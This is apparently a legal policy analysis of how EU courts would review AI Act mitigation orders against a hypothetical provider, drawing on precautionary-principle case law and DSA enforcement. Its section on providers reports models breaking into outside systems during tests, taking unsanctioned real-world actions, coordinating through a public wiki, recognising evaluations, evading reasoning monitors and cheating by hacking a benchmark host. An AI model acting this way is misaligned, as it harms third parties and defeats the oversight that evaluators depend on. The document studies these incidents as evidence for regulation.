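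Halden's score of 38% on 200 tasks would not refute the AI Office's result, because Halden made less effort to draw out the model's abilities. But the Commission would have to address that score. An order that said only that the AI Office had "taken a cautious approach" would be vulnerable in court, since judges could not tell whether anyone had considered Halden's evidence that the extra effort was unrealistic. If the Commission pointed to criminal groups that had made a similar effort in real attacks, that should be enough, since judges may not choose the right amount of effort themselves, just as they may not choose the right density.

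The Commission's evidence would also have to cover the steps between the test and the harm. Halden could argue that its safeguards stop most criminals from using the model for hacking, and that the AI Office tested it with the safeguards switched off. Such a test can show what the model can do, but to conclude that the model on sale was a serious danger, the Commission would need further evidence, for example that attackers regularly get round the safeguards.

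Close review would help Halden much less if the Commission accepted the 38% score but considered even that too high. The court could ask the Commission for evidence that a model with that score helps attackers do serious damage, and ask it to explain any difference in how it treated competitors. Beyond that, the court would have little to check, because no test result shows how much risk the public should accept.

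A win in court would not prove that Halden's model was safe. The Commission could run a larger test, respond to Halden's evidence and issue the same order again. If the model scored 55% again, the AI Office would need roughly 400 tasks to show with 95% confidence that the model could solve more than half of the pool. The Commission might also change its mind, as it did with the Tetra Laval merger, which it reviewed again and approved less than three months after judges annulled its ban.

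## How much evidence is needed when the science is uncertain

A court that examines the Commission's evidence still has to decide how much is enough. Testers may disagree about how dangerous a model is, and may not find out who was right until somebody misuses it. In other fields, the precautionary principle in EU law lets authorities act before the science is settled. The Commission would almost certainly rely on that principle against Halden.

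### Whether the principle covers AI models

Janssen and van Asselt note that the precautionary principle has no universally accepted definition. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with environmental policy, but judges have extended it. In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), a case about slimming pills, the Court of First Instance reasoned that the treaties require a high level of protection for health, safety and the environment in everything the EU does, and concluded that precaution was a general principle of EU law. In *Blaise* (Case C-616/17, 2019), the Court of Justice confirmed that the principle also covers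 internal market measures that protect human health.

The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention the precautionary principle, but the first article of the EU's pesticide regulation says that precaution underpins its provisions. A general principle applies whether or not a particular law repeats it, so a provider would have a fairly weak argument if it claimed that the legislator deliberately left such a clause out of the AI Act. The Act is mainly an internal market measure, and protecting health and safety is one of its aims.

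The principle therefore probably covers a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. It is less clear whether it covers manipulation or harm to fundamental rights, since the definition in *Artegodan* lists only public health, safety and the environment. Hacking could be covered or not, depending on whether it endangers lives. An attack that shuts down a hospital does, but the theft of a shop's customer list usually doesn't.

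The Code mentions the precautionary principle in recital (g) but draws only one specific consequence from it, which is that signatories should take account of how fast companies are adopting and improving models when they identify systemic risks. The recital does not specify who must prove what if the AI Office later disputes a finding. Still, a signatory would find it awkward to argue that precaution has no place in the dispute.

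Even where the precautionary principle applies, the Commission must still meet the conditions in the legislation. According to Lexploria's summary of a later damages case over the slimming pills, the court said that a medicine's authorisation must stay unless the Commission establishes one of the legal conditions for withdrawing it. For AI, precaution can therefore influence how much evidence makes a concern "serious and substantiated", but the Commission still needs such a concern, and an evaluation, before it can order mitigation.

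### Where conjecture ends

The leading case on how little evidence is enough concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals in low doses to promote growth. Doctors use related antibiotics against dangerous infections, and many scientists feared that bacteria in farm animals would develop resistance and pass it on to humans.

Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee for animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify the ban. It said a full risk assessment required figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as further evidence of a transfer, but the committee said it contained nothing new. The Council of the EU, made up of the member states' ministers, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics that December. Pfizer,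 the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

In September 2002, the EU's Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer and upheld a ban on antibiotic additives. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), authorities may act before a danger is fully apparent, but they may not act on "mere conjecture" or insist on zero risk. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. The authority then decides how much risk is acceptable, because that is a political decision rather than one for scientists.

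An authority that rejects its own committee's advice must also explain why. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, quotes the court's requirement that the explanation be "of a scientific level at least commensurate" with the committee's opinion. The Council met this standard by relying on three studies and on parts of the committee's analysis. Segnana approves of the requirement because it leaves the decision to politicians but gives judges something to check. If the Scientific Panel advised that Halden's model was safe enough, the Commission could still act against the model but would have to answer the panel's technical points.

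The EU would also have to answer Halden's own analysis. In *Artegodan*, the court held that the EU's medicines committee must explain any significant departure from expert reports supplied by the companies, and that this duty is particularly strict when the science is uncertain.

If studies cannot settle whether a risk exists or how large it is, an authority may still impose restrictions, as long as real harm would be likely if the risk materialised. The Court of Justice applied this test in *Gowan*, a 2010 case, and has repeated it since. In *Gowan*, it upheld rules that approved the fungicide fenarimol for only 18 months and a short list of crops. Regulators suspected that fenarimol disrupted hormones, but the methods for assessing that effect were still unsettled.

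The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021) shows more precisely how much evidence takes a risk beyond conjecture. In 2012, two studies in *Science* concluded that ordinary levels of certain neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, could considerably affect bee colonies. In January 2013, the European Food Safety Authority found high acute risks to bees from several uses, along with many gaps in the data. That May, the Commission banned most outdoor uses on around 100 crops. Bayer challenged the restrictions and lost, in the General Court in 2018 and on appeal in 2021.

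Scientists agreed that deaths of individual bees were correlated with danger to the colony, but they did not know how many deaths a colony could survive. The judges in *Bayer* accepted that this was enough to justify restrictions. Similarly, an AI model that solves more hacking tasks in testing will probably be more useful to attackers, but nobody knows the score at which serious attacks become likely. By the same reasoning, the Commission would not have to identify that score before acting.

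The Commission had also restricted spraying on leaves, which the food safety authority had not assessed. It could do so only if it had reason to assume that spraying posed risks similar to those of the uses already assessed. The Commission suggested two ways the insecticide might spread through a plant. The General Court rejected the first, movement down through the plant, because the studies on both sides were weak. It accepted the second, that spray fell on the soil and the roots took it up, and this was enough to uphold the restriction.

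In *Alpharma*, decided on the same day as Pfizer's case, the court went a little further. It allowed a ban on bacitracin zinc without a committee opinion on that antibiotic, because research had found that the risk of transfer was highest in the classes it belonged to. The AI Office might use the same reasoning to restrict an untested model that is nearly identical to one it has tested. It would have more trouble applying its test results to a competitor's model with different training and safeguards.

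### Who has to remove the doubt

In *Artegodan*, the Commission changed its mind about the slimming pills without new data. The EU's medicines committee reviewed the pills in 1996 because of a rare and usually fatal lung disease. It kept them on the market with revised product information, although patients lost only 2 to 5 kg on average and regained weight once they stopped. In March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the pills, citing a new medical consensus that an obesity drug should work for at least a year. It admitted that the committee had relied on the same data as in 1996.

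The court annulled the withdrawal, mainly because the Commission lacked the power to order it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00*, a press release, shows that the judges would also have annulled it on the evidence. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2003 on the question of power alone, without ruling on the evidence.

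*Artegodan* placed the burden of proof on the authority and held that the precautionary principle did not reverse it. But the burden was fairly light, because the authority needed only "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubts about safety or effectiveness, and did not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. A change in scientific consensus did not meet that standard unless it was based on new data.

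This would not help Halden much. The makers of the pills had official authorisations, which the court said allowed a presumption that the benefits outweighed the risks. No authority has approved Halden's model, and the AI Office's test is new evidence. *Artegodan* would help Halden more if the AI Office had expressly accepted Halden's results and then ordered a withdrawal a year later because experts had become more cautious.

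*Blaise* raised a different worry, that companies might bias the tests they submit. Environmental activists had damaged cans of glyphosate weedkiller in shops in south-west France, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *There are no grounds to question the validity of the regulation* (2019). When prosecuted, they pleaded necessity and precaution, saying they had wanted to warn shops and customers about the product's dangers. The French court doubted whether EU pesticide law respected the precautionary principle, partly because manufacturers supplied their own safety studies, so it asked the Court of Justice whether the law was valid.

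The Court upheld the law. It said that making the manufacturer prove safety serves precaution, because a pesticide is then not presumed harmless. The authorities must assess the manufacturer's studies independently and consider the most reliable data and the latest international research. They must not give the manufacturer's studies the most weight in every case, but they don't have to commission a second set of tests every time. By the same reasoning, the AI Office could give Halden's test less weight than its own, provided it could explain why its own was more reliable.

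In *Bayer*, the Commission first had to produce solid and convincing evidence that gave reason to doubt whether the insecticides met the approval criteria. Once it had done so, Bayer had to show that they did. The Court of Justice of the European Union described this as the initial burden of proof returning to the company, because the pesticide regulation had required the producer to prove its case when it first sought approval.

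The AI Act has no such starting point, because providers do not need approval. The closest equivalent is Article 55(2), under which providers "demonstrate" compliance, but that article covers how they comply, not how much risk may remain.

| | Medicines | Pesticides | Systemic-risk AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval before sale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who must first justify a restriction | The authority | The Commission | The Commission |
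| What happens once solid evidence raises doubt | The burden stays with the authority, but that evidence may be enough | The company must show that the product meets the criteria | No ruling; the burden probably stays with the Commission |

The last answer is an inference from Article 93, which makes a mitigation order conditional on the Commission's own concern. A court could instead follow *Bayer* and rely on the word "demonstrate". That would be a significant step, because judges would be extending to AI companies a burden that the legislator expressly placed on pesticide makers.

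Whoever bears the burden of proof, the Commission probably doesn't have to wait for the company's next study. Bayer wanted time to fill gaps in the data, but the Court held that the right to be heard did not include a right to produce new studies first. Halden could not insist on finishing its 200-task test before the Commission acted, but if it finished in time, the Commission would have to consider the result.

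### What "serious and substantiated concern" requires

At a minimum, these cases require the Commission to identify a particular harm and assess it using the best data available when it decides. The Commission must also have solid evidence that makes it reasonable to worry about the harm, and explain any disagreement with experts. "Substantiated" probably means much the same, since the courts forbid guesswork even when a law doesn't mention evidence.

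The AI Act seems to require more of the regulator than pesticide law does, in two respects. The Court let the Commission assess the risk of leaf spraying itself, without asking the food safety authority, whereas an order to mitigate an AI risk requires a formal evaluation. Missing data also counted heavily against Bayer, because the approval criteria had become stricter and the original studies were no longer enough to identify every risk to bees. A gap in Halden's testing might breach its duty to use state-of-the-art methods, but it would not by itself show a systemic risk. To order mitigation, the AI Office would have to find something the model can do, or tends to do, that is cause for concern.

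"Serious" could refer to how likely a harm is or to how bad it would be, since the Act's definition of risk includes both. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity first when it classifies AI systems. If judges read Article 93 the same way, weaker evidence would be enough for a biological attack than for a wave of card fraud. This fits the precaution cases, in which judges considered how grave the consequences would be if the risk were real.

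The cases matter even more for a withdrawal, because Article 93(1)(c) requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate" and does not specify what evidence is needed. The ban on conjecture in Pfizer's case partly fills that gap. If the Commission withdrew a model because of a thought experiment about what the model might do, with no supporting test or incident, it should lose a court challenge.

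### The complaint that precaution can justify anything

After the 2021 judgment, a Bayer spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2021) that the Commission now seemed to have "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, even if it was not new. This was largely right about starting a review, which the Court had held the Commission could do at any time without new scientific knowledge. But the Commission still needed solid evidence to restrict or withdraw a substance.

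The companies' record in court partly supports the complaint. Pfizer, Alpharma, Gowan and Bayer all lost. The makers of the slimming pills won, but they would have won even without the ruling on evidence. The titanium dioxide case shows more clearly that companies can win, although the result depended on what the scientific committee had left out. These cases suggest that judges control how the Commission reasons more than what it concludes, so an authority that examines the evidence carefully can usually be as cautious as it likes.

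Another difficulty is that withdrawing Halden's model could make some networks less safe, because security teams use AI models to find flaws before criminals do. Similarly, the judges in *Artegodan* said that the need to preserve a range of treatments was a reason to keep a medicine on the market when there was no solid evidence against it.

The principle does not always lead to a ban, either. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024) reports that the environmental group Pesticide Action Network Europe invoked precaution to challenge the renewed approval of the insecticide cypermethrin, and lost in the General Court. The Commission can therefore be less cautious than its critics want, as well as more cautious than companies want, which makes the principle more sensible but less predictable.

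The best defence of precaution is that if the Commission had to be certain before acting, the public would bear the risk in the meantime. This matters more when the harm cannot be undone. The judges in Pfizer's case stressed that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible. Similarly, once a provider publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off within minutes, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence before an outright withdrawal.

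### What Halden's numbers can prove

Halden's limit for release is 50%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 53% for Halden's first test and roughly 40% to 69% for the AI Office's test. Both intervals include 50%, so neither test alone establishes at that confidence level whether the model is above or below the limit.

The two scores differ by 17.5 percentage points, with an interval of about −4 to 39 points. If the two tests were equally good at drawing out the model's abilities, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. The results therefore don't prove that the AI Office's extra effort made a difference. They also don't show that the tests agree, because the true gap could be nearly 40 points, which would mean Halden's test missed a great deal.

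The same results lead to different winners depending on who has to prove what:

| What the court requires | What the tests show | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission must show with 95% confidence that the model can solve more than half of the pool | The AI Office's interval starts at 40% | Halden |
| Halden must show with 95% confidence that the model can solve less than half | Halden's interval ends at 53% | The Commission |
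| The Commission must show that "more than half" is more likely than not, using its own test | The probability is about 73% | The Commission |
| The same, but the court combines the two tests | 37 of 80 tasks solved; the probability is about 25% | Halden |
| The Commission must have solid evidence that raises a reasonable doubt about safety | 22 of 40 tasks solved in a careful test | Probably the Commission |

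The first two rows show the effect of the burden of proof. The tests and confidence level are the same in both, and whichever side has to prove its case loses. EU courts do not use the scientific convention of 95% confidence as a legal standard, but the side with the burden of proof still loses whenever its evidence falls short of what the court requires.

The probabilities again treat each set of tasks as a random sample, and combining the tests makes sense only if they measured the same thing. The Commission would object that the AI Office deliberately tried harder, so averaging the two results would hide the ability it was trying to find.

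Who has the burden matters less under the precautionary standard in the last row, because the Commission could probably meet that standard with its own test even if the burden never moved to Halden. The Commission might still meet it if three of the 22 successes turned out to be failures, which would cut the probability to about 38%. That is too low for "more likely than not" but perhaps high enough for a reasonable doubt about a model that could help attackers shut down hospitals.

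On Halden's larger test, a score of 76 out of 200 would have an interval of roughly 32% to 45%. Halden could then show with 95% confidence that the model solves less than half of the pool when testers make the effort Halden considers realistic. The larger test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't measure how hard a real attacker would try. If nobody has good evidence on that, the outcome again depends on whether the Commission must show that attackers would try as hard as the AI Office did or Halden must show that they would not, because the side with the burden of proof loses.

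## Who understands the models better, the providers or the AI Office

EU judges defer to the Commission on technical questions partly because its staff know more about them than judges do. The AI Office clearly has that advantage over the General Court, where nobody runs cyber evaluations professionally. A provider will raise the harder question of whether the office knows a model well enough to overrule the people who built it.

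### The AI Office's staff and advisers

The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's figures of 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

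The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 companies to have to comply. On that estimate, the AI Office's safety team has fewer than eight people per company, and perhaps fewer than three. They have to cover risks from biological weapons to manipulation, so only one or two may specialise in a given risk at a given company.

Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a civil society group that campaigns for full enforcement, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office's safety and compliance teams together have fewer than half that many. The group's target doesn't prove what the office needs, but the Commission has also requested more posts, which suggests that it considers the current number too low. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that has urged early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most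 capable models.

The office can also draw on people outside these teams. It has a post for a lead scientific adviser, and the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the 60-member Scientific Panel. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The Commission could therefore use ENISA's expertise in a dispute about hacking, but it would have to make the agency's work part of a formal evaluation before the results could support a mitigation order.

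### What providers know and what they miss

A provider has the model, the records of its training and use, and far more computing power than the AI Office. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Software flagged 9.2 million of the transcripts, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed those. A unit of 36 people could not do this without the provider's data, and probably not without a provider's model either.

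Yet Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents, had missed a fourth from January because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. The company noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so METR's involvement helped uncover the incident before METR had read any transcripts.

Safeguards can also fail without outsiders knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August. An official relying in January on the company's general description of its filters would probably have been mistaken about them.

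Providers may also be too quick to interpret their own incidents. Anthropic told the US Congress that a misconfigured test explained its models' break-ins better than misaligned goals did, and later walked that back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays this from a critic's list and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

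Public testers make mistakes too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

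The Commission was slow to respond publicly to the summer's incidents. In July, a European association of small technology firms complained to Soares of "silence" from Europe. By September, a Commission spokesperson was telling providers to "get their house in order". OpenAI had by then filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, although Cornelißen cites a report that the company's leadership had known for weeks. Even so, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the German MEP Axel Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

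According to Uuk, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question was sensible, but it shows how much the AI Office still depends on providers for information about their models.

A provider's finding that a model is acceptably safe depends partly on its ability to run tests properly and notice when something goes wrong, and these incidents are good evidence that this ability can't be assumed. None of them directly refutes such a finding for a model on sale. Anthropic's models, for example, were running without the cyber safeguards that customers get.

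### Probably right but poorly supported

The best public example of an outside check on a provider's finding concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. Anthropic wrote the report under its own safety policy, so it is not the Model Report that the Code requires, but it addresses much the same question.

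Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It also argues that its safeguards should limit the damage if it is wrong. This last claim is weaker, because Anthropic thought safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment.

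Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the Risk Report but had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

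These conclusions are compatible. A house with a dead battery in its smoke alarm is probably not on fire, because most houses aren't, but the alarm's silence is not evidence of that.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a test detects this tendency 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the tendency is still about 4%. A provider that declares the model safe will probably be right, but almost all of its confidence comes from what it believed before the test. If the test detected the tendency 95% of the time, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 0.3%.

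METR's reason for agreeing, that the model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, also may not hold for the next model. A provider that relied on this reason would have to list greater capability in its Model Report as a condition under which its finding no longer holds.

The three views of review would treat such a finding differently:

- If a provider's reasonable judgment stands, the AI Office would struggle to call the conclusion unreasonable, because a competent outsider shares it. It could still object to how the provider reached it, but the Commission probably couldn't order a new assessment.
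- If the Commission decides for itself, it can ask whether a best guess of "low" is good enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. A court that corrects only clear errors would probably accept either answer.
- If the Commission must prove its case, a review like METR's would not be enough for a mitigation order, because it would show only that the provider had failed to rule out a danger.

The last approach is less lenient than it sounds, because a weak safety argument gives the AI Office a very good reason to evaluate the model itself. Withdrawing a model because its provider wrote an unconvincing report would be much harder to justify.

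### Models that recognise tests

METR could not be confident in Anthropic's methods partly because it is hard to test what a model would do when it doesn't think it is being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how well the company's tests could detect misalignment, since the model might behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the limitations of its August report.

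The evidence grew in November. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

This limits what a test can prove in court, especially when the score is low. A model that solves 22 hacking tasks has shown that it can solve them, but a model that solves 15 may be able to solve more. Halden's larger test would not help with this, because if the model performed below its ability throughout, the 200 tasks would only measure that lower performance more precisely.

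High scores need checking too, because a model may have cheated. According to Stan, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. A court should check that the 22 successes came from solving the tasks rather than finding the answers somewhere, although stealing the answers from another company would also demonstrate hacking ability.

Tests are better at showing danger than at showing safety, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. Perhaps no provider could rule out a tendency to escape human control by testing alone. That is a good argument against putting the whole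 burden on Halden, but it also means that Halden can't treat a clean test as conclusive.

### Whether access and outside experts close the gap

METR later got much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

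*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published with what METR saw. Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A regulator with only the public version would not have known how close to two the estimate was.

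However, more access did not produce certainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. The AI Office could likewise get all the evidence it asked for from Halden and still disagree with Halden about what the evidence meant.

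Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Commission would have less of that problem, because it can demand information under the Act. But other scientists could not check the Commission's interpretation of evidence they had not seen.

Outside experts may not be independent of the providers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

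The objection about authority largely disappears if the Commission appoints the evaluators, because their access then comes from the Act. Evaluators' closeness to providers is harder to avoid. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's president was also one of the witnesses when a US Senate subcommittee examined the summer's incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Few organisations have this kind of experience, and they mostly get it by working with providers. The AI Office may often have to choose between experts who know the models well and experts who have no connection with the companies.

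The AI Office is trying to develop rules for choosing outside evaluators. In July it presented 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the organisations' response as positive, with some concerns, and the office's views as provisional.

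The office is also looking at "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a provider for an extended period with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on how such evaluations should work. The workshop's questions include who should grade the evaluators, how to settle disputes over what they may examine, and when a provider may redact their findings. The answers will matter to a court, because an evaluator who has spent months inside Halden would be a much better witness if Halden could not choose what they saw or published.

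### How a court could choose between experts

Anthropic and AISI have already disagreed about much the same evidence. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested in the scenario from AISI's incident. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement is reassuring if it comes from better training, but it may only reflect the models' greater ability to recognise a test.

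A judge would learn more by asking what each explanation predicts than by comparing the experts' credentials, which could not settle the question. Anthropic knows more about how it trained the models, but AISI has no product to sell. If the newer models behave well only because they recognise tests, their behaviour should get worse as the tests become more realistic. A judge does not need to know how to run the experiment to ask whether anyone has checked this. If the Commission relied on one explanation and ignored good evidence for the other, its decision would be as vulnerable as the titanium dioxide classification.

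EU courts can also appoint their own experts, though they rarely do. In *Wood Pulp*, a 1993 competition case, the Commission had inferred from similar price announcements that producers were colluding. The Court of Justice commissioned two expert reports and annulled most of the Commission's decision, because collusion was not the only plausible explanation for the prices.

Judges probably wouldn't apply that test to AI, because a mitigation order requires only a serious and substantiated concern, whereas the Commission had to prove the collusion. If they did apply it, the Commission would usually lose, since much of the evidence has more than one plausible explanation. The court's expert would more likely help with narrower questions, such as whether the AI Office's logs support its score. It might be difficult to find an expert who had worked for neither Halden nor the Commission.

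Halden and the AI Office disagree most about how much effort a real attacker would make, and neither is the obvious expert on that. Halden's engineers know best how their model works, and the AI Office can test it, but the answer depends on criminals and hostile governments. ENISA or a national cybersecurity agency may know more about them than either side does. Halden could not expect a court to defer to it on this point merely because it built the model, and the Commission would be much more convincing if it had consulted such an agency first.

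## How similar disputes were decided for online platforms, banks and chemicals

EU authorities have disagreed with online platforms, banks and chemical companies about risks that the companies knew better than any official. The Commission and the judges would probably reason about Halden in similar ways, but each field has its own legislation, so these disputes do not determine how a court would treat an AI case.

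### What platforms have to assess

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation, also has rules on systemic risk. They apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA lists four kinds of systemic risk without defining the term: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to minors and public well-being.

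Article 34 requires these platforms to assess such risks "diligently" at least once a year, taking into account their severity and probability. Under Article 35, they must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to mitigate them. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*.

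This wording gives the Commission more standards to enforce than the AI Act does. Providers must assess risks "diligently" and their safeguards must be "effective", whereas Article 55 of the AI Act only requires providers to "assess and mitigate" risks. Neither law specifies how much risk may remain.

### Temu's chargers and baby toys

The European Commission opened proceedings against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, in October 2024. In July 2025 it published its provisional view that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Much of the evidence came from mystery shopping, in which testers buy products as ordinary customers would. At that stage the Commission relied only on Article 34 and was still investigating Temu's safeguards, according to Spielwarenmesse's *Commission finds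 Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million, the largest DSA fine up to then and the first for a poor risk assessment. The only earlier fine, €120 million against the social network X, was for transparency failures (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. It had seriously underestimated how often EU customers were likely to come across illegal products. It had also not properly examined how its recommendation system and influencer promotion programmes could spread those products.

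The Commission thus challenged Temu's evidence, its method and its conclusion about the size of the risk. It did not say how many illegal products would have been acceptable. It didn't have to, because an assessment that gets the size of a risk badly wrong can breach Article 34 whatever the tolerable level is.

The press release leaves some doubt about how inaccurate Temu's risk assessment was. It says that a "very high percentage of the selected chargers" failed basic safety tests, but doesn't give the percentage or explain how the testers selected them. If they bought the cheapest unbranded chargers, most could fail even if most chargers on Temu were safe. The Commission also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities, but those authorities often choose to inspect goods that look suspicious. A court that followed *Tetra Laval* would want to know how representative the samples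 were. The complaint that Temu had not used evidence about its own site is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on the exact failure rate.

Temu then had to submit a plan to correct its assessment. The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its own site, with "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work. It has four months to produce an interim assessment.

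Three weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* (17 November 2026) gave its provisional view that Temu's safeguards are not reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) gives the details. Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check the reports it gets. If it closes one of a trader's stores, the trader can carry on through others. Temu also did not prioritise toys, electronics and cosmetics for physical checks, even though it had itself classed them as high risk.

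That last point is strong because it relies on Temu's own judgment of where the danger lay. The AI Office could similarly point out that Halden chose 50% as its limit for release, then ran a test too small to show whether the model was below it.

Temu can still inspect the Commission's file and reply to the November findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose another fine.

### Meta's scam advertisements and X's chatbot

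The European Commission is challenging both Meta's risk assessment and its safeguards in a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It found that millions of these advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 3 December 2026).

In the Commission's provisional view, Meta did not properly assess how severe or probable this risk was, and did not look closely enough at tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated content in which a public figure seems to have made money from an investment. The Commission also criticises Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam advertisements, and for giving users poor tools to report them.

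The Commission's argument rests partly on Meta's own first four annual assessments, in which the risk appeared and remained largely unchanged. This comes close to judging Meta by results instead of effort. Meta could reply that scammers adapt, so even good safeguards may only stop the problem from growing. The Commission has partly anticipated this reply by naming steps it thinks Meta should take, such as verifying who is behind an advertisement and exchanging warnings with banks.

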